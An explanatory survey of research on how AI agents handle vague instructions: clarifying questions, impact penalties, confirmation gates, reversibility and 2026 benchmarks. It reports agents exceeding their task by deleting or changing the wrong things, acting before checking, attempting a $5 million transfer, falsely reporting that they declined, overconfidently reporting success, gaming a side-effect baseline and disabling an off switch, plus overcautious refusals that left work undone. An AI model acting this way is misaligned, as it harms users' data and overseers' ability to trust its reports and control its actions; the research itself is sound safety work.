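Choosing questions by information gain can also lead an agent to ask the wrong one. Suppose the storage agent has no idea whether the user would prefer compressed files or a cheaper storage service, and thinks there is a 2% chance that a folder holds the only copy of something. Asking about the user's preference would yield one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss, while asking about the folder would yield only about 0.14 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer. An agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the preference, even though asking about the folder would protect the firm from an expected loss of $1,000.

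The value of information avoids this problem because it measures how much an answer would improve the outcome. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares it with information gain. The paper's agent, REVOIR, lists a few things the user might want, simulates how the user would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that used information gain instead got similar scores but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications with one of the models tested.

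REVOIR also did well at planning household tasks, such as making an omelet, for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked.

In some of these tests, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer with little effort. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because it often learned as much from acting and being corrected as it would have from asking. The same reasoning favored the archive, and it holds only when the first attempt does no lasting harm.

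In most of these experiments, researchers can only estimate what a question is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) sets up planning problems that a computer can solve exactly, and gives some of the facts only to a simulated operator. The solver computes how much each hidden fact would change the best plan. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent asks about the facts that matter or merely the ones it is unsure of.

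### Is the task difficult, or is the request unclear?

A low confidence score can have two different causes. An agent looking for a shirt might be unsure because the shop has hundreds that fit a detailed description, or because the user never mentioned a size. Asking the user helps in the second case, while in the first the agent just needs to look more carefully.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent rate how unclear the request is before each step, from 0 if it has one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the request's rating is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask for clarification. The method needs only written instructions, so it works with commercial models whose inner workings the designer cannot see.

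To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, online shopping and household chores, and ran five models on them. He compared his method with agents that gave a single confidence score and either discarded it after each step or kept it in their history. He scored them with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague tasks and few of the clear ones. On the household chores, his method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of agents that discarded their scores and 36% higher than that of agents that kept them.

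The results were weaker for shopping. With this method, GPT-5.1 had the best F1 of its three versions, but it still asked about only around a tenth of the vague requests. The extra self-assessment also seemed to distract the agents from their work. Across all the benchmarks, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with this one.

In a case like PocketOS, the request may have been clear enough. If so, only the second score could have prompted the agent to check before deleting, and only if the agent had doubted its own action.

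### Training a model to ask useful questions

Instructions have limited effect on a model that has learned to answer rather than ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a correct final answer and adds separate rewards for when it asks and what it asks.

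For timing, the model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query without asking earns nothing extra. The reward for the question itself depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The copy has to stay fixed so that the standard for judging questions doesn't shift as the model trains.

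In one example, a user asked for an amount from a table of tax figures for 2018 and 2019 without saying which year. A model that relied on prompting asked "Could you provide more context?", got little more than the original query in reply, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

The main test used questions about company finances, with another language model playing the user. The baseline was the same seven-billion-parameter model after ordinary training on examples of good clarification. It never asked a question and scored 0.581 for answer accuracy. CIGAsk raised this to 0.795. Two earlier training methods had reported 0.681 and 0.726, but with different models and test conditions, so the results are only roughly comparable.

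CIGAsk asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. An untrained version that could choose whether to ask asked more often on clear queries than on ambiguous ones. Without the added reward for timing, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous queries, and without the added reward for content, its answers after asking were less accurate. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset were ambiguous, so at CIGAsk's 87% and 26% rates, roughly three out of five of its questions would go to users whose queries were clear.

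CIGAsk shows that a designer can train a fairly small model to ask much better questions, but not that such a model would ask before deleting a database. Nothing in these tests was irreversible, and the penalty for failing to ask was 0.3 however harmful the mistake was. In terms of the formula, the training teaches the model about *p* and *q* but not *L*. A designer could make the penalty larger for more harmful mistakes, but would need training tasks in which an agent can do real damage to a simulated system. The simulated users were also cooperative and knew exactly what they wanted, which real users often don't.

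### Agents that are confident and wrong

These methods work only if the agent, or the system around it, can tell when a mistake is likely. Suppose the storage agent is wrong about the folders 2% of the time but estimates the risk at one in 10,000. It calculates that deleting them costs $5 on average, asking $5.50 and archiving $8.02, so it deletes them. Its arithmetic is correct, but at the true error rate, deleting them costs $1,000 on average. A better method for choosing questions would not help, because the agent has already decided not to ask.

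Agents do overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had the same models estimate the chance that each attempt would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's solutions worked 22% of the time, but after reviewing them, it estimated a 77% chance of success on average. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% when the true figure was 35%. Of the estimates for failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or more. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better.

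When the researchers told the reviewing model to look for bugs rather than check whether the solution was correct, the share of failures it rated as likely successes fell from 72% to 45%. Longer reasoning may not help in the same way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when given more reasoning effort, apparently because they used it to improve their answers.

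Many mistakes produce no warning. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. A misspelled field name caused an error message, which the agent could fix, but a bad business decision caused no error. The agent almost always reported success either way. Deleting the only copy of a client's records would also produce no warning, since the storage service would just confirm the deletion.

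The alternative is a confirmation gate, which doesn't rely on the agent being unsure. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a simple version for agents that act by writing code. Before any code runs, the system scans it for tools listed as sensitive, such as those that write to a database. If it finds one, it pauses until someone approves, unless the operator has set approval to automatic.

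Approval has to come from outside the model. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) makes this point about destructive tools that an agent might call because it misread its task. If the model can mark an action as confirmed, an overconfident model will do so. For the same reason, the designer cannot let the agent decide whether a step is dangerous enough to need approval.

Someone still has to decide which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels of reversibility. Its rules consider the details of a command as well as the name of the tool, because the same tool can make both harmless and permanent changes. In recordings of past agent runs, a gate that used these rules to decide when to require approval caught the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had led to an identifiable one. A simpler rule that separated reading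 from writing caught 18. The gate added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs, which suggests that a well-targeted gate need not interrupt people often.

These were attacks rather than misread instructions, but a gate that checks only the action should treat the two alike. The classification is less certain than those results suggest. Of the 148 ratings a reviewer approved with AI help, only 75 matched those in Waghmare and Sufi's own registry. They also found in experiments that whether someone can recover data depends on what the system saved beforehand, what has changed since, and which route they use to restore it. The PocketOS deletion had already shown that the route can matter a lot.

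With a gate, the designer can estimate *p* in advance from test results instead of relying on the agent's own estimate during a job. For the client records, the designer needs to know only that agents misread such requests more than about once in 9,000 times, and the error rate in the tests by Ji and colleagues was far higher.

A gate's weakness is that *q* may be low, since users may approve a deletion by mistake or out of habit. Even so, if the user caught only one mistake in twenty, the gate would save $50 on average for each $5 interruption. It would save far more if the agent listed the folders' contents and asked whether the firm had another copy.

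## What does a conservative reading require, and when should an agent refuse?

A designer can tell an agent to read instructions conservatively when it can't reach its user or sees no reason to ask. That could mean at least three things. The agent could read the instruction as narrowly as possible. It could compare the plausible readings and pick the action that would turn out least badly if it guessed wrong. Or it could act on the most likely reading, but only in a way that someone can undo.

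### Three kinds of caution

Decision theorists often define "least badly" in terms of regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action the agent could have taken had it known what the user meant. Under the minimax regret rule, the agent finds the largest regret each action could bring and picks the action with the smallest maximum.

These rules can disagree about the storage account. Suppose "free up space" might mean either of two things. The user may want some routine tidying, in which case the old folders matter and nothing is urgent. Or the firm may need room for a large upload tonight, and the old folders can go. The agent has four options, with these illustrative costs:

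| What the agent does | Routine tidying, old folders matter | Room needed tonight, old folders can go | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the trash | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Moves the old folders to the 30-day archive | $208 | $1,008 | $1,008 |
| Deletes earlier versions of current documents | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Deletes the old folders | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Emptying the trash frees too little room, so the firm misses its upload. Moving files to the archive frees enough, but it takes all night, so the upload starts late. Deleting earlier versions makes room at once, but if the firm needed one of them, someone may have to redo $500 of work. The best option in each column costs nothing, so each cost in the table is also the regret for choosing that option.

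An agent that reads the words narrowly empties the trash. One that minimizes its maximum regret deletes the earlier versions, and one that acts only in ways it can undo uses the archive. They agree only that the old folders should not be deleted.

The narrow reading is the weakest of the three because it is based on the request's wording rather than on consequences. If the user had typed "delete the old folders", the narrowest reading would destroy the client records. Minimax regret accounts for consequences, but the agent has to list the possible readings and estimate how bad each mistake would be, so it can't account for a reading it didn't think of. An agent using this rule will also choose a small permanent loss over a larger temporary one. Reversibility requires much less guesswork because the agent only has to know whether it can undo an action. It is therefore the best default for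 an agent working alone, with minimax regret as a check on what the reversible option might miss, such as tonight's upload.

Minimizing maximum regret is different from minimizing the worst possible loss. Suppose that under the second reading the firm will lose an extra $60,000 whatever the agent does, because a client has already canceled. The worst loss is now $60,000 whether the agent deletes the client records or the earlier versions, so comparing only worst losses gives no reason to prefer either option. The regrets haven't changed, because the extra $60,000 is the same for every option. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules in simulated planning problems, and plans that minimized maximum regret came much closer to the best achievable result.

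### Penalties for closing off options

Most of the formal work on side effects comes from reinforcement learning, where the designer states the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. The formula leaves things out, just as an instruction does. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase even if its reward function doesn't mention vases, but an agent making an omelet has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelet, so they subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward instead. The agent then makes a lasting change only when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

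Their penalty, relative reachability, measures how many possible futures the agent has closed off:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

Here *x* is the current state of the world and *b* is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The sum runs over every possible state *s*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent could get from *x* to *s*, ranging from 0 if it never could to 1 if it is already there. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus *β* times *d*, where *β* sets how much side effects count. Once the agent deletes the client records, it can no longer reach any state in which the firm has them, so the penalty is large.

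A simpler measure would only check whether the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid, where a box blocked the agent's way. Moving the box in any direction made the exact starting position unreachable, so every push received the maximum penalty. The agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. When the penalty used relative reachability instead, the agent pushed the box to the side, where it could still be moved.

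A firm cares about more than which states it can reach, though. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not include what the user really wants, and the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

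Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, numbered by *i*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

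where *R* is the reward for the actual task, *λ* is the weight on caution, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the storage agent has two auxiliary goals, finding client files and storing new ones, and doing nothing scores 10 on each. Deleting the old folders changes the scores to 0 and 12. The penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, or 0.6 after dividing by the scale of 20. Archiving the folders changes the scores to 9 and 12, for a scaled penalty of 0.15. Turner and colleagues set *λ* at 0.67 in most of their tests. If the task reward is 1 for deletion and 0.9 for archiving, subtracting *λ* times the scaled penalty leaves about 0.60 for deletion and 0.80 for archiving, so the agent archives.

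The formula also penalizes the agent for freeing space, even though that was the point of the job. Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

The tests of AUP used five gridworlds. In four, the agent had to avoid, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, and blocking a pallet that was already moving toward someone. In the fifth, it had to take a vase off a conveyor belt and not put it back. An agent without a penalty failed three tests. The full version of AUP passed all five, while relative reachability in its original form disabled the off switch and put the vase back.

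Five random auxiliary goals were enough in these tests. This is because unrelated goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will often protect the one the user forgot to mention. But if the designer set *λ* above 1, the agent never finished the job, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option.

### Least impact compared with what?

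Both formulas need a baseline, and critics of impact penalties have focused on it. The obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

Another choice is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent that has collected its reward for rescuing the vase can then reduce its penalty by putting it back on the belt, because without the agent the vase would have fallen off and broken. A storage agent with the same incentive would free the space, report success and then restore everything.

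Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this also removes the incentive to clean up. An agent that opens the front door to go to the shops should close it again if the wind could knock over a vase. Under this comparison, though, the agent has already been penalized for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it. Similarly, an office agent that pauses the backups while it moves files gains nothing by turning them back on.

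The baseline problem is easier to manage in software than in these examples because software can record who changed what. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested ways to undo an agent's change after other, valid changes had followed it. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the later work, which is much the same mistake as taking the sushi off the belt. Saving only the parts the agent was about to change worked best, as long as the system knew exactly which parts those were. An office agent can therefore use a record of what its own changes replaced as its baseline and leave everyone else's work alone.

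Designers also have to test against that baseline, which the usual tests don't do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that its automatic checks confirm the result the user asked for but not that nothing else changed, so an agent that also creates an unwanted second record still passes. Unwanted writes were rare in that study, but in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks, often while appearing to do the job properly.

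### Treating the goal as evidence

Impact penalties make the agent careful about everything. An agent can instead work out which parts of its goal it has reason to doubt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, but the robot can't infer her view of lava from that, because any value for it would have produced the same behavior in her tests. Similarly, an agent can't infer from a reward function written for scratch files how its designer would want it to treat client records.

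The robot works backwards from this. It assumes that Alice's function led to good behavior in the places she had in mind, and it assigns a probability to each possible true goal accordingly. It then draws a sample of those goals and plans for the worst of them. In the simplest version, it picks the route *ξ* that maximizes

min *w* · *φ*(*ξ*)

where *φ*(*ξ*) describes the terrain along the route, *w* is the set of weights that one possible goal puts on each kind of terrain, and the minimum is over the sampled goals. Since some of those goals make lava terrible, the robot goes around it.

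Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were about 5% lava. Robots that took the reward function literally drove through the lava much more often than robots that planned for the worst case. Planning for the worst case still helped when the robot had no label for lava and only saw unfamiliar sensor readings. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because this complicated the link between sensor readings and reward and made it harder for the robot to infer what to be uncertain about.

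A robot like this avoids everything unexpected, even something good like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer about anything it was unsure of, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later added such questions to the method.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, combine strict caution in acting with minimax regret in asking. Their robot sorts the things it could change into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise. To turn off a switch across an office, it could cross a carpet, move a box or open a door, but it may not know whether the user minds. It can ask one question about at most *k* of these things, and it picks the question *q* with the smallest maximum regret:

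MR(*q*) = max [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

Here *c* is the set of things the user would in fact let the robot change, *q*′ is any other question of the same size, and *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the robot's best permitted plan once it has asked *q* and heard the answer. The maximum is over all *q*′ and *c*, so the robot considers the case in which asking *q* instead of another question would lose the most value. It never asks about things that no good plan would touch, such as a box in the far corner.

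In 1,500 simulated trials, a robot crossed a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets it might not be allowed to dirty. The method found the best question by this measure much faster than checking every question would. A quicker method that built up its question one step at a time did noticeably worse when all ten carpets mattered and the question could cover only four. Zhang and colleagues also considered things the robot may change if it changes them back, such as a door it must close before it finishes. That permission would suit the storage agent, because a user who won't allow a deletion may not mind a move.

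### From gridworlds to language models

None of these methods can be applied directly to an agent with access to a firm's files, so researchers have kept the ideas but replaced the calculations. Relative reachability, for example, compares every pair of possible states, which is feasible only in a very small world.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from other language models and penalizes actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. However, the method needs a harmless default, and it controls the average rate of violations rather than rare disasters.

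Other work concentrates on reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for their five levels, but use a list that people write in advance instead of computing anything about future states. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar list of how each tool's effects could be reversed and at what loss. Before the agent's call runs, the system searches for a series of calls that would undo it and scores the series by its weakest step. A call that nothing can reverse scores 0, a perfect reversal can score 1, and canceling for a fee falls in between. The system refuses any call that scores below 0.80.

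The test of this check used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on average (out of 1) with the check, and the two strongest scored lower. Across all the tasks, the check helped in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The strongest model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. A likely reason is that customers often want things that cannot be undone, and the check applies whether or not they asked for them. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

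The results suggest that reversibility should not be the only test. If the owner of the storage account clearly asks for permanent deletion, perhaps because a privacy law requires it, archiving the files would be wrong. Choosing reversible actions is a way to handle doubt about what the user wants, so it is less useful when the request is clear.

Designers also try to keep a model's behavior close to that of someone they trust. Many penalize it during training for drifting too far from a base model that predicts what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in theory that this penalty can fail to restrain a very capable agent when the agent is compared only with a prediction of what a trusted person would do. They also found some evidence of the problem when they trained a language model, though they thought the systems of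 the time were too weak to show it in full.

An agent that understands its tools does not necessarily ask when a task is unclear. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained several versions of a small agent, then gave them tasks that left unclear which contact the user meant. None learned to ask.

### Making actions reversible

Designers don't need any of these formulas to build an agent that can undo its work. The simplest measure is to replace the delete tool with one that moves files to an archive. The archive can't count toward the storage limit, or the agent will free no space.

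A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. The storage agent could produce a list of folders, sizes and dates, and a user who sees "Client records 2019" on it will probably object. Some tools have no dry-run mode, so the agent has to predict the result. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each candidate action, discards those whose predicted results break a safety rule, and defers the decision if none are left. The paper also notes that most language-model agents can't reliably make such predictions. Even an accurate dry run can go out of date if a colleague saves a file to one of the folders before the real run.

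A snapshot saves the current state before a change. It should be stored where the command making the change can't reach it. PocketOS, for example, lost its backups along with its database. A snapshot also can't undo everything, such as a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which the harness can always roll back, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part.

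Rolling back the agent can cause new damage. If the harness returns it to a point before it made a payment, the agent may have no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found this problem in systems that don't record which outside actions have already gone through. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps a memory of what the agent learned on the abandoned attempt.

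In a staged rollout, the agent changes a small part of the system, checks the result and then continues. This works well for a software update on a hundred similar servers, because a failure on the first two does little damage and helps predict what would happen on the rest. It works badly for deleting the old folders, because each one may hold different records, so deleting ten of them safely is little evidence that the eleventh is safe to delete.

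When an action can't be undone exactly, another may compensate for it, as a refund does for a mistaken charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has designers mark in advance whether each step can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for steps that can't be compensated for at all.

All of this is common in databases but much rarer in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found any rollback method in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still. A designer who wants an undo function will probably have to build it or choose outside services that offer one, as Railway now does with its 48-hour window.

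### When caution does harm

Doing nothing can be the most damaging choice. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where taking no action would probably cause a crash. Using inaction as the baseline also distorts the penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that would crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

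Inaction can also cause harm in office work, though more slowly. A server may have a security flaw that attackers are already using, but the patch might break an application. A web address may expire at midnight, but nobody has approved the money to renew it. An agent that treats inaction as safe would leave the server exposed and let the address lapse, and the firm might never get the address back.

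These cases count against inaction as a default, but not against caution in general. In a regret table, waiting is one more row with its own regrets. The agent could take a snapshot of the server, install the patch, and roll it back if the application fails. The renewal fee may be trivial compared with losing the address. The designer can also have the agent ask, at the start of a long job, what it may do if something urgent comes up while the user is away.

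A penalty on all change can also stop an agent from doing anything useful, because almost anything a program does alters a log, a timestamp or a temporary file. Lindner and colleagues argue that when the environment is this sensitive, a strong penalty prevents all action and a weak one allows real damage. Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter, so "least impact" always depends on somebody's values. This is hard for a robot operating in the physical world but easier for an agent managing a storage account, where a designer can safely assume that losing a document matters and changing a timestamp usually doesn't.

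Caution can also leave the job undone without anyone noticing. If the agent empties the trash and reports that it has freed up space, the user will go home and the upload will fail overnight. Much of the $3,000 in the table comes from finding out too late. A cautious agent therefore has to tell the user what it left undone. If it reports at six in the evening that it freed two gigabytes, and that most of the space it could still free is in old folders it did not touch, the user has time to decide.

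### Stopping, reporting and refusing

An agent should refuse only when every plausible reading could do serious harm, the agent has no reversible way to act on any of them, and it can't reach anyone who could settle the question in time. If one reading is safe and useful, the agent can act on it. If the agent can undo its work, it can go ahead and report what it did. If someone can answer, it should ask whenever the question is worth the interruption.

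Zhang and colleagues turned a version of this into a procedure in a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020). The robot again has to turn off a switch, but now every route changes something the robot has no permission to change. It asks about one thing at a time until it either has permission for a complete route or knows that no permitted route exists. Suppose one route crosses the carpet and all the others go through the same door. If the user rules out both the carpet and the door, the robot stops after two questions and tells the user it can't do the job safely. A safe plan has to achieve the goal, so the procedure doesn't count staying still as one, even though that would avoid every side effect.

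That robot can always get an answer, but an agent whose user is asleep can't. The agent can't show that the job is impossible, only that it doesn't have permission yet, so it should usually postpone the dangerous step rather than refuse the whole job.

Suppose the storage service has no archive, deletion is permanent and the user has gone to bed. An agent that refuses says the instruction is too vague and does nothing. An agent that stops and reports can still remove exact duplicates, which loses no information, list the old folders with their sizes and contents, and leave a question for the morning. Both agents protect the client records, but the second leaves the user with a short decision instead of the original job. Refusing outright is better when the user's answer wouldn't help, as when they have already ruled out every safe route. It may also be the only safe choice if the harness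 can't pause a step.

Stopping partway through a job can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If an agent stops in the middle of converting a database to a new format, both the old and new software may be unable to read it. The agent therefore has to look for irreversible steps before it begins. If it finds one it has no permission to take, and stopping there would leave the system broken, it should decline the job at the start. Otherwise it can put that step last, so that everything before it can still be undone while the agent waits for an answer.

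## How do current agents handle vague instructions?

An agent can ask a question or postpone a dangerous step only if it notices that it needs to. Four benchmarks from 2026 measured how often agents notice this. Newer models have replaced several of the models tested, so the results need checking against system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

### Guessing at the target

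Ji and colleagues built the UnderSpecBench benchmark from 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. They based each task on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. In one task, the agent has to delete outdated branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository, and in another it has to silence an alert.

Each task began with one complete instruction, which was then varied in three ways. The action and the target each had four levels of clarity, and the instruction placed the work either where a mistake would stay contained or on a shared or live system where it would spread. This gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across a task's versions, so any difference in behavior came from the wording. After each run, a program checked whether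 the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

The test covered five pairings of a model with a harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 ran in the OpenCode harness. Haiku also ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex harness. All five pairings ran with confirmations switched off.

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the pairing of model and tool. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the agents often took no action, and the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Haiku in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode both went wrong in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek went wrong 1.7 times as often overall because it acted in 83% of its runs, compared with 48% for Haiku.

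Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, meaning that the agent did the right thing and nothing more. When the instruction said something like "the old one" and several items fitted, 8.6% were. Part of that drop is built into the test, because only one candidate counts as correct and a guess will often miss it. It is more revealing that so many agents guessed at all. Haiku in Claude Code became more cautious, acting in 65% of runs with a named target and 36% with the vaguest one. DeepSeek hardly changed, acting in 83% and 81%.

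Vagueness about the action mattered less, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted. This is probably because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. The storage account's owner would therefore protect the client records better by naming the folders to clear than by explaining at length why the firm needs space.

Even when instructions named the target, agents did more than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. This overreach occurred in 14.4% of runs that involved managing a team's list of work, 59.8% of those that involved deploying software and routing traffic, and 77.2% of those that involved infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two areas, agents have to work through settings that many things share. An agent that silences one alert by editing a general rule may silence others that nobody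 mentioned.

### Higher stakes do not make agents more careful

A careful person checks more when a mistake would be worse, but the agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Outright refusals rose from 0.5% of runs to 1.0%. No agent's rate of acting changed by more than about five percentage points. This was a fairly weak test of caution, though, because it changed only the wording of the instruction and compared just two levels of severity.

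*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a wider range of models, gave a similar result. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs only in one detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, a contradiction or a tool that fails. The agent passes only if it does the first task and declines or asks about the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

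The 17 models passed 45.7% of the pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The models correctly judged 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not have. About half of the pairs asked only for information, while the rest asked the agent to make a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Models held back correctly in 58.5% of the cases that involved a change and 61.8% of those that did not.

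Agents respond to *p*, the chance that they have misread the instruction, but hardly at all to *L*, the loss if they have. This is their biggest difference from pharmacists and contractors, whose duties grow with the seriousness of the possible harm.

Some agents also acted before checking for problems. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop came up during the task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on.

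A cautious agent should also report what it did, and Liu and colleagues found that these reports can be false. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the runs that involved a change. A user who believes nothing happened has no reason to check an archive before it expires, so a false report can make a recoverable mistake permanent. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent took no action but never told the user why.

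### Limits that nobody mentioned

The storage agent endangers the client records because nobody told it to leave them alone. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of gap in instructions separately from other gaps. The researchers adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder, and wrote a complete version and six incomplete versions of each. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) were either vague or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

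They gave separate scores for finishing the task and for obeying the constraints. The table shows the results as percentages of runs. The last column shows an estimate of how often the agents would have done both if someone had answered their questions.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Both, with answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
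| Goal vague | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context vague | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent with an unclear goal usually fails to finish, and the user can see that. When the constraints are unclear, the agent still finishes about as often but breaks them along the way, so a user who judged it by its finished work would notice nothing wrong. Averaged over the last two rows, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance fell by 73 points.

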